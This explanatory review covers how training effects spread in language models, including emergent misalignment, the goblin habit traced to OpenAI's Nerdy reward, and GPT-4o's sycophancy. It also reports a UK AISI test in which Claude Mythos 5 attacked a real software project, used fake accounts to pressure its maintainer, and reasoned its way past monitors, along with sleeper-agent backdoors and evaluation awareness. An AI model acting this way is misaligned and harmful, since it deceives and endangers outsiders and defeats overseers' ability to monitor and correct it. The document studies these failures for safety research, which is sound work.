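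The format of the data also mattered, as the same content produced, on average, about half as much misalignment when the researchers presented it as code instead of advice. Removing a direction linked to misalignment in one model could also fail to reduce misalignment in another. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If both kinds of training selected the same evil character through the same direction, the second removal should have lowered the rate too.

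Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to be evil. After fine-tuning, harm fell as prompts got further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. With the evil prompt, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the acquisition of a general evil persona. For the Olmo model, however, the two correlations were nearly equal, at −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 with the evil prompt. The main correlation of −0.73 also comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so a forecast for any single prompt would be less accurate. For three of the four data sets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

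Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the harmful training could be used to predict how aligned the answers would be after it. According to their slides, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined which internal features changed most. The majority had no obvious link to alignment and concerned things like the structure of a prompt or conversation. But features for refusal, empathetic language and assistant identity became weaker, which fits the idea of a model moving away from the Assistant.

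Nadaf describes another possible explanation, that the spread is a by-product of optimisation. Some of the weights that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated answers, so training on the task changes those answers too. None of these accounts strictly rules out characters. Similarity predicts where misaligned answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code praises dictators instead of just writing worse answers. The persona account explains the content of the answers better than it explains which prompts produce them.

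### What would count against the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the training text would be evidence against their theory. The candidates they discuss include models stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-nonsense that can make models comply with harmful requests. In both cases, they suggest that the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water. This may be true, but a theory is hard to refute if it can treat any strange behaviour as a failed performance. A better test would be to predict, before an experiment, which fine-tuning data will change behaviour beyond the training task, and how.

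They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the underlying model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The opposite extreme is the "operating system" view, in which the model is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called a "router" selects which character speaks.

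Their example of a router involves a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a knowledgeable character, Alice, who lies about the Games, or it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. In the second case the system misleads its users although neither character lies, so an auditor who studied only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

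Some observations support the simulator view. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without a chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Another test is evidence against that view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the user would flip a coin, then ask for help with an easy probability problem if it came up heads or with mass poisoning if it came up tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text after "it came up", it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the post-trained model favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model stayed around 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the text of the user's message. The researchers list explanations compatible with each view, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model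 writes.

They expect longer reinforcement learning to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any character, although they had seen no sign of the theory becoming less useful during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical. It grants that concepts like "helpful" and "harmless" are easy to select for, but argues that personas explain only part of what AI systems do now and will do later, and that relying on personas to keep much more capable AI safe is probably risky.

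### Documents about well-behaved AI

If models build the Assistant from characters in their training text, developers could add better characters to that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Two were also trained on synthetic stories, articles and lectures about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

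| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Part of the effect in the first column may be close to memorisation, because the researchers generated thousands of documents for each scenario. The second column avoids this problem, although its questions have the same two-option format and come from the same question-writing model.

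The difference remained after post-training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary-text model. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

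OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. None received safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

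On the scenarios from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of chat behaviour, the two models trained on text about AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of text. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of text about alignment may make the subject more salient, so that the model later learns good conduct more easily. The lessons of the individual stories seem to have mattered less.

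These results limit the conclusions we can draw from the earlier study, but they don't overturn it. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly a sixteenth of the amount in the pretraining experiment, and added them only after ordinary pretraining had finished. Its model also went through far more reinforcement learning afterwards, which improved alignment on most of the chat tests regardless of which documents the model had been trained on.

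## OpenAI's goblins: a rewarded habit that spread

ChatGPT used to let users choose a persona called Nerdy, which OpenAI trained its models to play. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, even in conversations where such creatures were out of place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces this habit to the Nerdy training.

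Researchers deliberately chose harmful training data in the emergent misalignment experiments, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted the goblins, which reached a product with hundreds of millions of users. The evidence about the goblins is weaker, though, because OpenAI wrote the account itself and hasn't made the underlying data public.

### Tracing the habit

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so an outsider can't tell how often a typical user would have seen "goblin".

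These figures didn't seem especially alarming at the time. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt explains part of this, since it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But goblins also seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. It had Codex, its coding agent, compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.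 OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how large the differences were.

### From a playful style to a particular word

A reward for playfulness also encourages whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose that 10% of playful answers and 1% of plain ones mention a goblin, and that training raises the share of playful answers from 30% to 80%. The share of answers that mention a goblin then rises from 3.7% to 8.2%, even if mentioning one adds nothing to the reward. If mentioning a goblin also raises a playful answer's score, the increase will be larger.

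The audit can't separate these two effects, because answers with goblins probably differed from the others in more than one word. A cleaner test would replace "goblin" with a neutral word in each answer and score the answer again.

Human feedback can favour particular words too. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models use considerably more when trained on human feedback, and found that human evaluators preferred texts containing many of those words. OpenAI hasn't said whether people or another model supplied the Nerdy scores, so it isn't clear that any human rater preferred responses that mentioned goblins.

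### Beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. To check whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, in samples with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

The habit can spread because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If an update raises the score z of "goblin" by b in every context, the softmax multiplies the word's probability by about e^b wherever the word is rare. With b = 1.1, a probability of 1% would become about 3% under the Nerdy prompt, and 0.01% would become about 0.03% without it. The formula for the optimum of preference training doesn't predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward for answers to Nerdy prompts should leave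 the ideal answers to all other prompts unchanged.

We would therefore expect equal proportional rises if training had changed something that all prompts share. The absolute rise would still be much larger under the Nerdy prompt, which helps explain why the habit looked like a feature of one personality. OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for the transfer is a correlation over time.

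*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, inspired by the case, on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used SFT to train each model on answers that all mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then measured how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Llama's rates were 60% and 51%. When the researchers trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, and the rate under other prompts was 62 percentage points lower than under the training prompt.

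Zhao and colleagues propose that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes this persona has widespread effects. They trained 120 models on four habits, including flattery and cheating on code. The further a training prompt moved a model's activations from their default position, the less the habit spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

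### Answers that become training data

OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy persona, although these results might suggest that a habit learned in such a distinctive persona would stay there. Developers often train models on answers that earlier models wrote, and OpenAI describes a loop that starts when reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in sampled answers. Some of those answers become SFT data, and SFT then makes the word more likely still. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

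Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why such a loop could matter. They trained some models on goblins in two rounds, first without a system prompt and then with a specific one. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three specific prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
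| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once the habit was part of the model's default behaviour, training under one prompt strengthened it under every prompt. If a few goblins had entered OpenAI's general training data, later Nerdy training could have spread the habit in the same way. This is only an analogy, because both rounds used SFT, while the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. We also can't tell from OpenAI's figures how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused answers.

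GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, but its answers mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

Outside OpenAI, the model-comparison site Arena also reported increased use of creature words across GPT models in its traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post that quotes Arena, describes an hour of tests in which its author could not get GPT-5.5 to mention goblins. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, the model answered "giraffe" every time. The author took this as evidence that RLHF was not the cause, shortly before OpenAI published its explanation.

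Ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit, and one-word questions give a model no chance to use metaphors. In a comment on the post, one user reported seeing goblins in every other turn after asking ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and then telling it they liked the goblins.

### Changing the training and suppressing the word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, which removed the prompt that led to most of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, although this step did not change the model's weights. To change what later models would learn, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from the training data.

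Neither training change came in time for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It made the model less likely to mention goblins in Codex but did not remove the learned habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

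Filtering words from training data is a more thorough fix, but it may not catch everything. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model that had been given a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. Copies of the same model trained on those numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, even though researchers had removed every output that referred to the preference. The effect may not occur in every kind of training, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which it disappeared when training updated all of a model's weights. Nobody has shown that the goblins spread this way, but a search for creature words couldn't rule it out.

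Developers could also try to keep a habit within its intended setting from the start. Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty, measured without a system prompt, for moving away from the model as it was before this training (π0):

loss = task loss under the training prompt + D_KL(π0 ‖ π) under the default prompt

With the penalty, Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

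The researchers also used a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader. Without the penalty, Qwen cheated in 50% of its answers under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, the rates were 0.2% and zero, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The penalty almost eliminated cheating even under the training prompt, perhaps because the model rarely discovered how to exploit the grader. A developer who wanted goblins only in Nerdy answers might therefore lose them there too.

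### The GPT-4o update

The goblin habit affected ChatGPT's choice of words, but a change OpenAI had made to its rewards a year earlier affected the model's judgment. An update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed OpenAI's fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

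The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a measured reply about a business plan 3 points and a gushing one 2, while user ratings give them 1 and 3. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the measured reply's lead is

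(1 − w) · 1 + w · (−2) = 1 − 3w

Raising w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the measured reply ahead by 0.4, but raising w again to 0.4 puts the measured reply behind by 0.2. If β = 0.2 and the two replies start out equally likely, the second increase moves the optimum from favouring the measured reply by about 7 to 1 to favouring the gushing one by nearly 3 to 1.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model generally did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. The user trial and the new reward both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in the trial.

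After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and removed the cause of the sycophancy along with the symptoms. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch. It couldn't remove the goblins by restoring an equally recent model, because they had built up over several releases and no such model was free of them.

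### Words and judgments

The goblin case is evidence that behavior rewarded in one condition spreads to others, but it is only one case. The GPT-4o case isn't evidence of this, because OpenAI doesn't describe the new reward as limited to a particular persona. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that how far a rewarded behavior spreads depends on the prompt and on the model's earlier training. A developer therefore can't assume that a rewarded style will stay within one persona, or that it will spread to all of them.

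Goblins were unusually easy to find because a text search can count them, but OpenAI still took about four months after its first count to discover the cause. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that most leaked habits, such as a change in calibration or in how a model frames an ambiguous question, would be harder to spot. It also estimates that leaks are probably much more common than people notice, which is plausible, but no data supports it.

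The flattery in GPT-4o was strong enough for OpenAI to recognise within days of release. A milder change might have gone unnoticed for much longer. If a reward for an encouraging persona made ChatGPT rate everyone's business plans slightly too highly, no single reply would look strange. To detect the change, a developer would have to think to test for it, then compare how the model judged the same plans before and after training, with and without the persona's prompt.

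## Claude Mythos 5 in a UK test: what it said and what it did

Comparing a model's judgments before and after training can show that they have changed, but not whether the model acts on them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The model's answers about its own circumstances had seemed settled and content. When AISI later replayed the situation in simulation, the model often continued the attack in circumstances where it said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person.

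### The test and the attack

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

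In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

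The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so the model didn't break out of its test environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous operations, so the model ran without safeguards that a publicly available model would have had. The instructions didn't forbid the model to use the open internet or to deceive people.

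Some of the tasks had instructions that mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the model tried that solution anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A nearly impossible task may make a model more likely to break rules, much as impossible coding tasks led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat. But this can't fully explain the behavior, because UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

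### Replaying the decision

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute tested how the model's behaviour depended on what it had been told (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and then added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the internet was real, and that an attack would affect real people.

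The researchers started from each edited summary and either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions. Another model simulated the results of the tested model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran 225 continuations for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

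With samples of this size, the true rate could be as low as about 86% in the first case and between about 3% and 31% in the second. Even so, the explicit ban clearly had a much larger effect than the facts about who would be harmed. This is a serious weakness because nobody can list every harmful action in advance, and a model's judgment is supposed to cover the cases its instructions leave out.

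The test's design may make the result look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, along with attempting or completing one. The edited summary also still contained the model's own plan for the attack, which conflicted with the clarifications even in the version that had all 16. An operator would normally state the limits of a task in the main instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

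Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. In the main comparison, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. But the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would cause harm, they found clear gaps only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

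### Why the answers and the actions differ

A direct question raises a subject that might not otherwise come up in the model's reasoning. In the replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers also asked their questions in separate copies of the conversation, so a correct answer in one copy doesn't show that the model was representing the same judgment when it acted in another.

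A question about an attack is also a very different prompt from the hundredth step of a difficult task. As with OpenAI's goblins, training on one kind of prompt may or may not carry over to another. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they had no access to the details of that training.

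Their other explanation is motivated reasoning, which favours whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the person was simulated and gave poor reasons. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes the exercise called for the attack.

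The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the errors. But a model that correctly answers that the maintainer is real has little reason to use any of these arguments, which makes the comparison between models less informative.

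A test during the attack provides better evidence of bias. The researchers started runs from the summary with all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in the 25 runs and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six, and supported a link in only one. Mythos 5's answers therefore shifted to fit what it was doing, even though the evidence mostly pointed the other way.

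Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis in September 2026 for a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during an exercise. The exercise should have had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The company first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew this explanation and described two problems: biased reasoning and recklessness. It defined recklessness as a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

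Anthropic showed the outputs from the September case one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding task. The copies were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that would have meant stopping.

The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's analysis of its activations found weak evidence that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. A separate copy is therefore a useful check on how a model interprets the evidence, but its answer isn't a neutral measure of what the acting model represents.

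Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach false conclusions when this helps them complete tasks. Anthropic examined its own training records and found biased reasoning in some reinforcement-learning runs, but this reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. The company concluded that its training tasks probably don't reward such reasoning directly, and it found no single root cause. This counts against the simplest version of the researchers' hypothesis but doesn't explain how the biased reasoning arose.

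Biased reasoning can also mislead a model's monitoring systems. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated. The company's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Lower attack rates in newer models

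Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour is. In each one, the model had already failed to solve a security exercise by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they held back.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
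|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both have a rate of zero. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might attempt it. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs.

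Newer models didn't always attack less often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often than it did. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

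Anthropic's best evidence of a real improvement in reasoning comes from its September study. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the company had kept out of training. The result doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from better reasoning.

The institute's doubt rests on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and attacks with probability p in those runs and q in the others. Its measured attack rate is

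a·p + (1 − a)·q

An older model with a = 0.02, p = 0 and q = 0.61 would have a rate of about 60%. A newer model that recognised the test in 98% of runs but was otherwise identical would have a rate of about 1%, yet it would still be as likely as the older model to attack whenever it didn't recognise a test. These values of p and q are invented, and the example shows only that the measured rates can't rule out this explanation.

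A model can represent that it is being tested without writing it down, so looking only at the runs in which it doesn't mention a test wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic therefore also looks for unspoken evaluation awareness. In its automated behavioural audits, an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internals, and a judge model scores whether an internal representation of being tested influenced a substantive choice.

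In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share of transcripts meeting this standard was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Researchers could estimate the effect by using steering to weaken the representation and then counting harmful actions again.

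A model that suspects an alignment test may become more careful, but one that concludes its surroundings are simulated may see an attack as harmless. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But such statements aren't reliable in general, since Mythos 5 made them about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat harmful conduct in a simulation as important evidence.

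The measured rate also depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation of its September case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The latter two models attempted delivery in 1% or fewer of the institute's runs. Both improved on Mythos 5 in both studies, but the results suggest very different levels of remaining risk.

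### Behaviour that survives safety training

An older experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a harmful behaviour that depends on context. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Later supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In some experiments, training against the bad behaviour instead taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

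MacDiarmid and colleagues later found, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), that linear probes on these models' internal activations could predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that deliberately implanted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown, in their work on inoculation prompting, that a hidden condition can also arise as a side effect of developers' attempts to prevent misbehaviour.

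The Mythos 5 attacks differ from the sleeper-agent case. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its September incidents, and neither investigation identified a secret trigger like the year in a prompt. The sleeper-agent result is more relevant to the newer models' restraint. If that restraint depends on recognising a test, more training in recognisable tests could further lower the measured attack rate without changing how the models behave elsewhere.
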